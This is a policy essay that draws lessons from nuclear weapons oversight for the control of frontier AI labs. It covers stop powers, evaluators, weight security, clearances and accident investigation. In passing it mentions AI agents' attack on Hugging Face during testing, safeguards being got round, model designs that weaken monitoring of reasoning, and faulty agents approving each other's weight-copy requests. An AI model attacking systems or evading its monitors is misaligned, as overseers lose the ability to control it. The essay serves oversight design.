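A developer that writes its own safety case can also decide how hard to look for mistakes in it. Weapons programmes therefore give people outside the design team some authority, which can include any of four powers. The first is to inspect the work by entering the site, reading the records and testing the product. The second is to report findings to someone outside the organisation. The third is to give advice that managers must hear but may reject. The fourth and strongest is to stop the work until someone fixes the problem. Announcements about AI "oversight" often leave it unclear which of these powers the overseers have.

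### Who holds each power in weapons work

The government inspectors inside weapons factories work for the Defense Contract Management Agency, part of the Pentagon. They can check records, report defects, demand corrections and refuse the finished product. From July 2023 to July 2024 the Pentagon refused new F-35 fighters with an upgraded computer system because the software was unfinished. Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft and parked them, which did no harm because a parked fighter is not dangerous. Refusing the finished product is a much weaker safeguard for AI, because a model can attack another company's computers while its developer is still testing it.

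The Pentagon relies on a standard contract clause to halt work. The clause lets the official in charge of a contract stop all or part of the work for 90 days, and the government compensates the contractor for the extra cost. A regulator would need a law to do the same with a model that the state never ordered.

A safety group reviews each nuclear weapon together with the aircraft or missile that carries it, and drafts the rules that crews must follow. The group can report and advise, but more senior officials make the decisions.

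The US Navy's reactor authority, Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover built up from the late 1940s, has all four powers. Its director answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department and serves for eight years, so an impatient superior can't easily wait for a replacement. Its representatives in shipyards and laboratories report to headquarters rather than to the local manager, and it can halt work it considers unsafe. Naval Reactors also oversees the design of the reactors, so it is not entirely an outsider. But it is independent of the commander who wants the ship at sea and the shipyard that wants to finish on time, and its engineers know reactors as well as the contractors do. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 cited it as an example for NASA, whose safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money.

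### What the Drell panel found

In 1990 three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, carried out an independent review of nuclear weapons safety at the request of the armed services committees of Congress. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), says the government had long treated safety as less urgent than military performance because it believed its designs and procedures were already safe enough. The record seemed to support that belief. No American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since bombers stopped flying on airborne alert in 1968.

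The panel was less confident, and particularly worried about the Navy's new Trident II missile. Its warheads sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could itself detonate, and they used a conventional explosive that was likely to go off in a violent accident. A safer explosive was available, but it had only about two-thirds as much energy for the same weight, so a warhead would need more of it. The designers had made these choices in 1983, and by 1990 nobody could say with confidence how likely a handling accident was to spread plutonium.

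Insiders already knew about many of the stockpile's problems. An earlier presidential task group had found that in 1973 engineers identified ways to make the weapons safer, but that the government didn't begin modifying them until 1984. A 1988 review for the Energy Department had warned that attention to safety had waned. More usefully, the Drell panel explained why such warnings had so little effect. The service that would use a weapon always chaired its safety group, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who objected to a weapon might therefore be opposing the people who controlled his career. At the Energy Department, the senior post responsible for warheads had been vacant or filled by a temporary official for more than three years.

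To correct this, the panel recommended a "red team" for each weapon, staffed by people who had taken no part in developing it. The team could not stop a weapon itself, but if the designers rejected a warning, it could go directly to the secretaries of defense and energy, who had that power. The rival weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, would lead the reviews of each other's designs. In a dispute, the weapon would have to be proven safe, and a lack of evidence that it was unsafe would not be enough.

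The results were mixed. Before the panel reported, the government had already taken some short-range missiles off its alert bombers and modified some nuclear artillery shells. The two departments later set up a joint advisory committee on surety, as the panel had recommended. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers themselves off alert and withdrew nuclear artillery, mainly because the Cold War was ending. This removed many of the older dangers. But the panel could only advise, and its advice did not prevail on the most expensive question. The Navy kept the Trident warhead with its original type of explosive.

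Its rules for a red team would suit an AI lab with little change. They depend on the reviewer having no stake in the product and being able to reach someone with authority, neither of which depends on nuclear physics.

### What outsiders can do at AI labs

In January 2026, Brundage (2026) and a large group of other researchers warned that outsiders could not reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims were accurate. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations followed in November. An evaluator who can read internal logs and question staff will notice things that a visitor testing the finished model would miss. But the lab grants this access and can end it. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups objected that such commitments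 "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September has the same weakness. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes its measures, including the audits, as largely voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". On 4 October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton wants to turn the accord's commitments into action and is considering making companies report incidents. Mandatory reporting would help the government find out about accidents but would not give it more power to prevent them.

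An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary here too, and the White House has kept the method of review secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that the review's real use is to warn the government early about new capabilities, not to certify that a model is safe. If so, a completed review is not evidence of safety.

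State laws go further in some respects. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a safety bill for frontier models, before two members of Congress released a draft federal AI bill in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In California, one new law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another, AB 1405, sets up a register of auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law gives anyone the power to stop a model. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations, still only proposals, that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also require companies to undergo independent testing during training as well as before release.

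The European Union has the strongest powers already in law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Because these powers apply to models offered in Europe, the Commission probably could not halt a training run in California.

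Several bills in Congress would let the federal government stop AI work, but they differ on who would hold that power. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted material, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) test models before release. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

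| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Who can order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the lab agrees to | The lab | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Whatever the auditors examine | The company | Voluntary |
| June executive order | The model, for up to 30 days before wider release | The developer | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Documents and the model | European Commission, for models offered in the EU | Law |
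| California's audit laws | What independent auditors assess | Nobody yet; a state power is proposed | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted material | Commerce secretary | Bill |
| American AI Security Act | The model and its safety tests | In effect the NSA, before release | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports | Homeland Security Department | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | What registered evaluators review | A federal judge | Private draft |

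The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a definition can undermine a power to stop work. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

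Any of these bills could change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

### A proposal modelled on weapons plants

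*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 with no named author or organisation, copies nuclear and military practice more openly than any of these bills. It criticises letting AI developers police themselves when the Pentagon puts its own staff in contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens. It proposes a common scale of hazards, federal examiners inside the labs, and penalties for companies that conceal serious risks.

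The AI scale would follow the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Government agencies would publish it within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require particular safeguards. The Energy Department can start from the amount of radioactive material in a building, because a given quantity of plutonium is equally toxic wherever it is. The AI scale would have to start from capability evaluations, which are less exact.

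The department assigns nuclear buildings to categories by how much harm a release would do if the safety equipment did not work, so a good filter on the chimney does not move a building into a lower category. An AI scale should likewise rate a model with its refusals and filters switched off. Otherwise a lab could cite its safeguards to argue for a lower rating, which might not require those safeguards.

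The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, which is more than most labs' outside evaluators can demand, but the document does not explicitly say that they could stop anything. The Pentagon's inspectors don't need a general power to halt a factory because their employer is the customer and can refuse the product. Examiners at OpenAI or Anthropic would be inspecting something that other people buy, so without a legal power to stop work, they would lack much of the influence that the Pentagon's inspectors have.

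### Stops ordered by the state and chosen by the company

The US government has already forced two AI models offline without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

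Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone had checked Amazon's claim. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on export-control law, but the model never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to a computer in the United States. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order had no legal authority.

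By contrast, the labs imposed their own pauses. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models, then resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic reported in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

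These pauses affected training and testing, where the summer's incidents had happened. The June order cut off customers but did not require Anthropic to stop any training. The labs also understood their own problems well enough to pause particular activities. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each lab decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. A lab that is losing customers to a rival has a strong reason to resume early.

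The June order showed that a government can act against a lab's commercial interest within a day, but it lacked a process for testing the evidence. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants published thresholds, fixed time limits and someone accountable for the outcome. She points out that export rules for encryption long stated which key lengths needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Companies therefore knew their obligations without learning what the intelligence agencies could do. The same division would work for AI if officials published the capabilities that trigger a review and kept the test questions secret.

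### An industry that inspects itself

Some people hope the labs can police one another. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, proposes the nuclear power industry as a model. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt every company that owned a reactor, because public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46%. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all its plants.

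INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, often including staff on loan from other power companies. It grades the plant and shares the results with the companies' chief executives but not the public, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner's chief executive in front of peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure.

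*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes the limits of peer pressure. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not do enough in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. INPO could explain what was wrong, but the company changed only because a regulator had the power to close the plant.

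AI labs share a reputation, and a disaster at one could lead to strict laws for all of them. But they compete much more fiercely than power companies did in 1979, when most utilities had a local monopoly and lost nothing by teaching another company how to run a reactor. A visitor from a rival lab might learn a training method worth billions of dollars. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, who could share safety findings without revealing how the models were built.

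Bhardwaj accepts that such a body could become a cartel that uses safety to keep out smaller firms, or a public-relations exercise. He answers that self-policing works only with outside verification and a state that can step in. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body closer to this, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. AI labs can therefore adapt INPO's method, but it can't replace a regulator, and the US government does not yet have one for frontier AI.

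### Capture, scarce experts and delay

Inspectors who spend years inside a company may come to see its problems as the company does. Economists call this capture, and it has happened to bank examiners, who are a partial model for the inspectors in the November framework. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and hesitated to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen capture happen within three weeks.

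Rasser replies that the lack of an agency does not prevent capture. In June, he argues, a company's unverified claim about another company's product led directly to a government order, which is a purer form of capture. This is a good argument for having an agency, but it does not show how to keep one independent. Other programmes have some practical safeguards. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one power station, and the Drell panel barred a weapon's developers from its red team. The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point because a developer would choose its own verifier from the licensed organisations and could pick a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign the verifiers and charge the developers for their work.

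Expertise is harder to arrange. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the bill on NSA reviews, says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Few people understand how frontier models are trained, and most of them work for the labs. Nuclear weapons had the same problem in 1990, when the Drell panel noted that the experts were concentrated in a handful of contractors and laboratories. The panel proposed about a month of training for new officials and a change in the law to let specialists serve in government and then return to their old jobs.

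Lending staff in this way makes capture more likely, since an inspector who expects to return to a lab may not want to offend it. Labs could lend specialists who teach and assist examiners but do not decide whether work may continue. Many checks also need less expertise than design work. An inspector who could not build a monitoring system could still notice that a lab has no record of testing its latest repair.

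The last common objection is that inspection will delay useful products and help foreign competitors. The American AI Security Act would limit the NSA's review to 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. A safer version would let the agency ask a court for more time if it could show what it still needed to test.

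A stop can also come too late. Under Anthropic's draft bill, an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge that grave harm, meaning losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, was foreseeable and imminent. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so it could have ended before the report was due. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for a report.

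American mining law is quicker because a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected area at once. The owner can challenge the order afterwards before an independent commission. An examiner at an AI lab could have the same power to stop a training run or a test. The stop might last 72 hours, after which the lab could resume unless the regulator had persuaded a judge to extend the stop.

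## Controlling staff, secrets and model weights

An examiner who can halt a training run must learn a lot about how the lab trains its models, so each new examiner is another person who could leak its secrets. Nuclear weapons programmes face the same risk from their inspectors, engineers and guards, and rely on four main rules to manage it.

A security clearance is an official judgement that someone can be trusted with secrets. Investigators look into the applicant's debts, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, partly to find out whether a foreign government could bribe or blackmail them. Compartments limit what a cleared person may know to what the job requires, so one spy cannot reveal every secret.

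The two-person rule protects against someone who has passed every check and later decides to misuse a weapon. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to the weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The personnel reliability programme is meant to identify people who are loyal but may no longer be fit for nuclear duties. Supervisors and medical staff watch for heavy drinking, drug use, mental illness and carelessness, and members must report their own problems and their colleagues'. In the mid-1970s the programme covered more than 100,000 Americans and removed roughly 1 in 25 of them each year.

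These rules did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British team. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Fuchs needed the information for his work, so compartments did not keep it from him. He could also memorize much of it, which a second person in the room could not have prevented.

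### Who can copy the weights

A frontier model's weights are too large for anyone to memorise. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. A thief has to copy the weights from particular computers, so the two-person rule can work for them as it does for warheads.

Suppose that 500 employees can each copy the weights alone, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is

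1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

Limiting access to 20 people reduces the chance of theft to 2%. If copying also takes two people acting together, a theft requires at least two thieves among the 20, and the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. This assumes that people become thieves independently. A spy who recruits a colleague, or persuades one to approve a request without reading it, has a much better chance of succeeding.

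Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its more than 100 security controls included requiring two people to authorise access to model weights. The two-person rule used for weapons applies to AI unchanged, including the requirement that both people understand the task. A lab also has to make sure that AI agents don't take the place of either person. If an engineer's agent requests a copy of the weights and a colleague's agent approves it, a single fault in the model behind both agents could defeat the rule.

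Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy two terabytes in under six hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds,

or about 231 days, which gives the lab's staff time to notice. The limit works equally well against a human thief and an AI agent. But a lab cannot apply it to its whole service. A company that sends its customers a trillion word fragments a day, at about four bytes each, sends out four terabytes, twice the size of the model. It has to limit each connection separately and check that nobody is hiding pieces of the weights in the traffic.

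*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. The attackers' budgets are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
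| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | $1 billion |

To reach the highest security level, the lab would keep its weights on a network isolated from the internet, with strict limits on the few connections allowed. It would guard and search the data centre, inspect hardware for tampering before installing it, and vet everyone with access. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach this level, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Isolation also makes it hard to sell public access to a model, so this level suits a model in training better than one already on sale.

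The labs have been less precise about how much security they have achieved. Anthropic designed its May 2025 controls to stop criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or attackers with a state's resources. That is roughly RAND's third level at best. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended the second level for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. It did not claim to have reached either. A regulator would learn more by asking which kinds of attacker a lab has hired people to imitate, and how far those people got.

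Even perfect security for a lab's weights would not stop a rival from training its own model on the answers the lab's model gives. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Guards and isolated networks don't help against this kind of copying, so the lab has to detect it in its customer traffic.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, a November article in the legal journal Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. RAND's scale supports their argument because it includes billion-dollar operations by foreign states. A company has little commercial reason to prepare for such an operation, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on people who are neither its customers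 nor its shareholders.

But state help could come with state control. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks that governments will inevitably treat frontier AI as a security matter and that the risks justify some of this. He fears that doing so will give control of the technology to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, and he wants security measures that also distribute power. A law could do both by setting the standard for protecting weights, paying for part of the work, and giving the agencies that help no right to use the model.

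### Secrets that are not weights

An insider can do damage without accessing the weights. On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found it on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. The FBI also alleges that he had used an AI assistant for about a month to look for information about meeting-room calendars. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

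Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. A prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. But the week before, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

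Whatever the court decides, an AI lab can easily ban phones and recorders from rooms where staff discuss secrets and search those rooms for hidden devices, as weapons laboratories do.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working as an engineer at Google in 2022 and 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account. He avoided detection by pasting text into a notes program on his laptop and converting the notes to PDFs. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

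Insider-threat programmes look for this kind of behaviour by comparing records that a thief would have trouble keeping consistent, such as badge scans, travel and file transfers. AI labs can adopt these programmes with little change, but should extend them to AI agents, which may have an engineer's access to files without having passed a background check.

### What clearances would cost a lab

Dubach says a security clearance takes an average of 243 days, or up to a year for the highest level with a lie-detector test. This matches the US government's published averages for Top Secret clearances in 2024, which were about eight months. Secret clearances took between four and five months. A 2004 law set a target of 60 days for most applications.

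An outside biologist who needed a clearance to help with a 30-day government review of a new model would miss it if the clearance took 243 days, which is long enough for eight such reviews in a row. Reviewers who already have clearances are in short supply, since by Dubach's figures about 4.2 million Americans hold one and at least 500,000 cleared jobs are vacant.

Clearances would also make it harder to hire from abroad, because they are normally open only to American citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A rule based on nationality has already disrupted Anthropic. A June 2026 order restricted access to two of its models for foreigners, including its own foreign staff.

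Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. The Manhattan Project depended on immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. Among those who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, Klaus Fuchs was an immigrant, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were born in New York.

Clearances would therefore need changes to suit AI. A regulator could require background checks only for the few dozen people who can reach the weights or switch off their protection, and could make foreigners eligible. American law generally forbids a lab to reject permanent residents for these jobs because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

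The personnel reliability programme would need similar limits. The armed forces can read a missile officer's medical records, while American employers face legal restrictions on asking about health. A lab could apply the programme to the same few dozen people and move anyone whose judgement was in doubt to other work at the same pay. Otherwise staff might hide a drinking problem to keep their jobs, and the programme would make the lab less safe.

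### Do secrets stay secret?

The nuclear record also gives reasons to doubt that secrecy does more good than harm. Toby Ord draws on the Soviet spying at Los Alamos in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), and Hatz explains that he uses it to argue against proposals to leave AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord argues that even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so the leading developer would have little time for safety research.

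This is a good argument against relying on secrecy to gain time, but a weaker one against guarding the weights. After Fuchs told the Soviet Union how the bomb worked, the Soviets still needed years to build a reactor and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as soon as they have enough suitable chips. Stolen weights are more like a stolen bomb than a stolen blueprint, and the United States guarded its bombs much more successfully than its blueprints.

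Keeping ideas secret has sometimes partly worked. Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leo Szilard, which Hatz also reviews, finds that his efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. A French team refused his request for secrecy in 1939 and published its results. The next year American physicists withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had measured less pure graphite, decided to use heavy water instead, which was much scarcer. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI researchers would notice just as quickly if publication in their field stopped in the same way.

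Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) make a different objection in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. According to Hatz, they argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. For example, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. He relied largely on secret information about the world's uranium supplies, which most of the scientists who expected a Soviet bomb within about five years could not examine.

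Secrecy can also cause accidents. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how his colleague Emilio Segrè saw workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant handling large tanks of uranium solution. Water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start with much less uranium in solution than when it is dry. The workers did not know this because the Army had not told them what they were making. Feynman went to Oak Ridge with instructions to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the facts. The Army agreed, and engineers redesigned the plant.

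An AI lab could make the same mistake by not telling the team that builds test environments what a new model can do. Compartments should therefore restrict staff's access to the weights, and to training methods they don't need, but never to information about the dangers of their own work.

American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone writes them down, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The rule does not transfer to AI, because universities and companies around the world do the research and the same discovery may improve both a model's abilities and its safeguards. Apart from this rule, presidents can classify only information that the government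 owns, produces or controls, so they cannot classify most of a lab's own research.

### Publishing findings while guarding the weights

Supporters of strict security may reply that a lab can guard its weights and still publish what it has learned about their dangers. The Drell panel did something similar in 1990, when it disclosed what was wrong with the Trident warhead without explaining how to build one. In practice, however, the information a lab would publish overlaps with the information it would keep secret.

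| Information | Value to a thief or attacker | Value to a safety reviewer | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high | High for some tests | Reviewers, on the lab's computers |
| Failure rates | Low | High | Everyone |
| Test questions | Moderate | High | Reviewers |
| A way round the safeguards | High until the lab fixes it | High | The lab and regulator first, then everyone |
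| Training methods and model design | High for rivals | Sometimes high | Reviewers and the regulator |

Reviewers need the weights for the most demanding tests, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive. They can run these tests inside the lab and take out only their conclusions. Software companies already have a method for handling newly discovered flaws. Google's security researchers, for instance, usually give a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. This method works for a model on the lab's own computers, but not for downloaded copies, because the lab can't fix them.

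Model design is the hardest case. Developers now detect some dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If a lab finds a faster design that makes this reasoning harder to read, the design is a valuable trade secret, but outsiders should know about the danger of weaker monitoring. The lab could hardly explain that danger without revealing something about the design.

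In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information by sharing some with an outside safety organisation, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers replied that they had worked within the norms of the time and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source for a news report about new OpenAI designs that are harder to monitor, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

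OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It also said it would still bring in outside assessors, and it signed agreements with four organisations the next month. This counts against the researchers' fear that it would use the dispute to withdraw. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals because the evidence is confidential.

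A clearance system or reliability programme at an AI lab would give its managers a way to remove critics, so employees would need a right of appeal to someone outside the company. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that examined his old Communist associations and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death, because the process had been unfair.

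California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier labs since January 2026. A company may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not protect reports to outside safety organisations, so an employee who asks an independent researcher whether a danger is real risks dismissal. The officials an employee can tell may not understand the technical problem.

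The federal government is adding more secrets. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the June 2026 executive order created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026) observed that the administration had still not published its framework. It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. It makes sense to classify a test that involves real weaknesses in power grids, but if the list of duties is also classified, outsiders can't check whether a lab has met them.

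A regulator could reduce these conflicts by agreeing in advance with each lab on a list of information that staff may share with approved outside reviewers, who would promise to keep trade secrets confidential. To withhold a safety finding or dismiss someone for sharing one, a lab would have to show that disclosure would help a thief, an attacker or a rival, not merely embarrass the company. An official with access to the evidence would judge the lab's claim.

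## Investigating accidents and learning from them

The findings companies most want to keep confidential are often about accidents. Nuclear weapons programmes have had about eighty years of accidents to learn from, and no US weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion. A regulator should ask how much of that record is due to learning rather than luck before copying how these programmes handle accidents.

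### Thirty-two accidents and no detonation

The Defense Department's official list, published in 1981, describes 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. It includes crashes, fires and bombs dropped at sea, but leaves out many smaller events. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained records of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents, involving 1,250 weapons, between 1950 and 1968 alone.

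The list does not cover laboratories, where two physicists at Los Alamos died after accidents with the same plutonium core. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around the core to find out how close it was to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium. He dropped one onto the core, which gave off a burst of radiation, and he died 25 days later. He had been working at night without a colleague. The following May, Louis Slotin showed colleagues a similar experiment, lowering a metal shell over the core and using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped people from doing such experiments by hand only after this second accident.

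The crash near Thule in January 1968 began when seat cushions near a heating vent caught fire. Weaver reports that fire destroyed all four of the bomber's weapons, and that clean-up crews shipped about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water to the United States. The air force cancelled its airborne alert flights the day after the crash, seven years after the Goldsboro crash had shown how dangerous they were.

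In September 1980 an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and throwing the warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate or leak. Weaver counts this as the most recent American nuclear weapon accident, but smaller incidents have continued. In 2008 a maintenance crew at an air force base in Wyoming went to check a faulty sensor in a missile silo and discovered that a fire had broken out unnoticed five days earlier. A battery charger leaking hydrogen, poor ventilation, heavy use of duct tape and a flammable shotgun case had all contributed.

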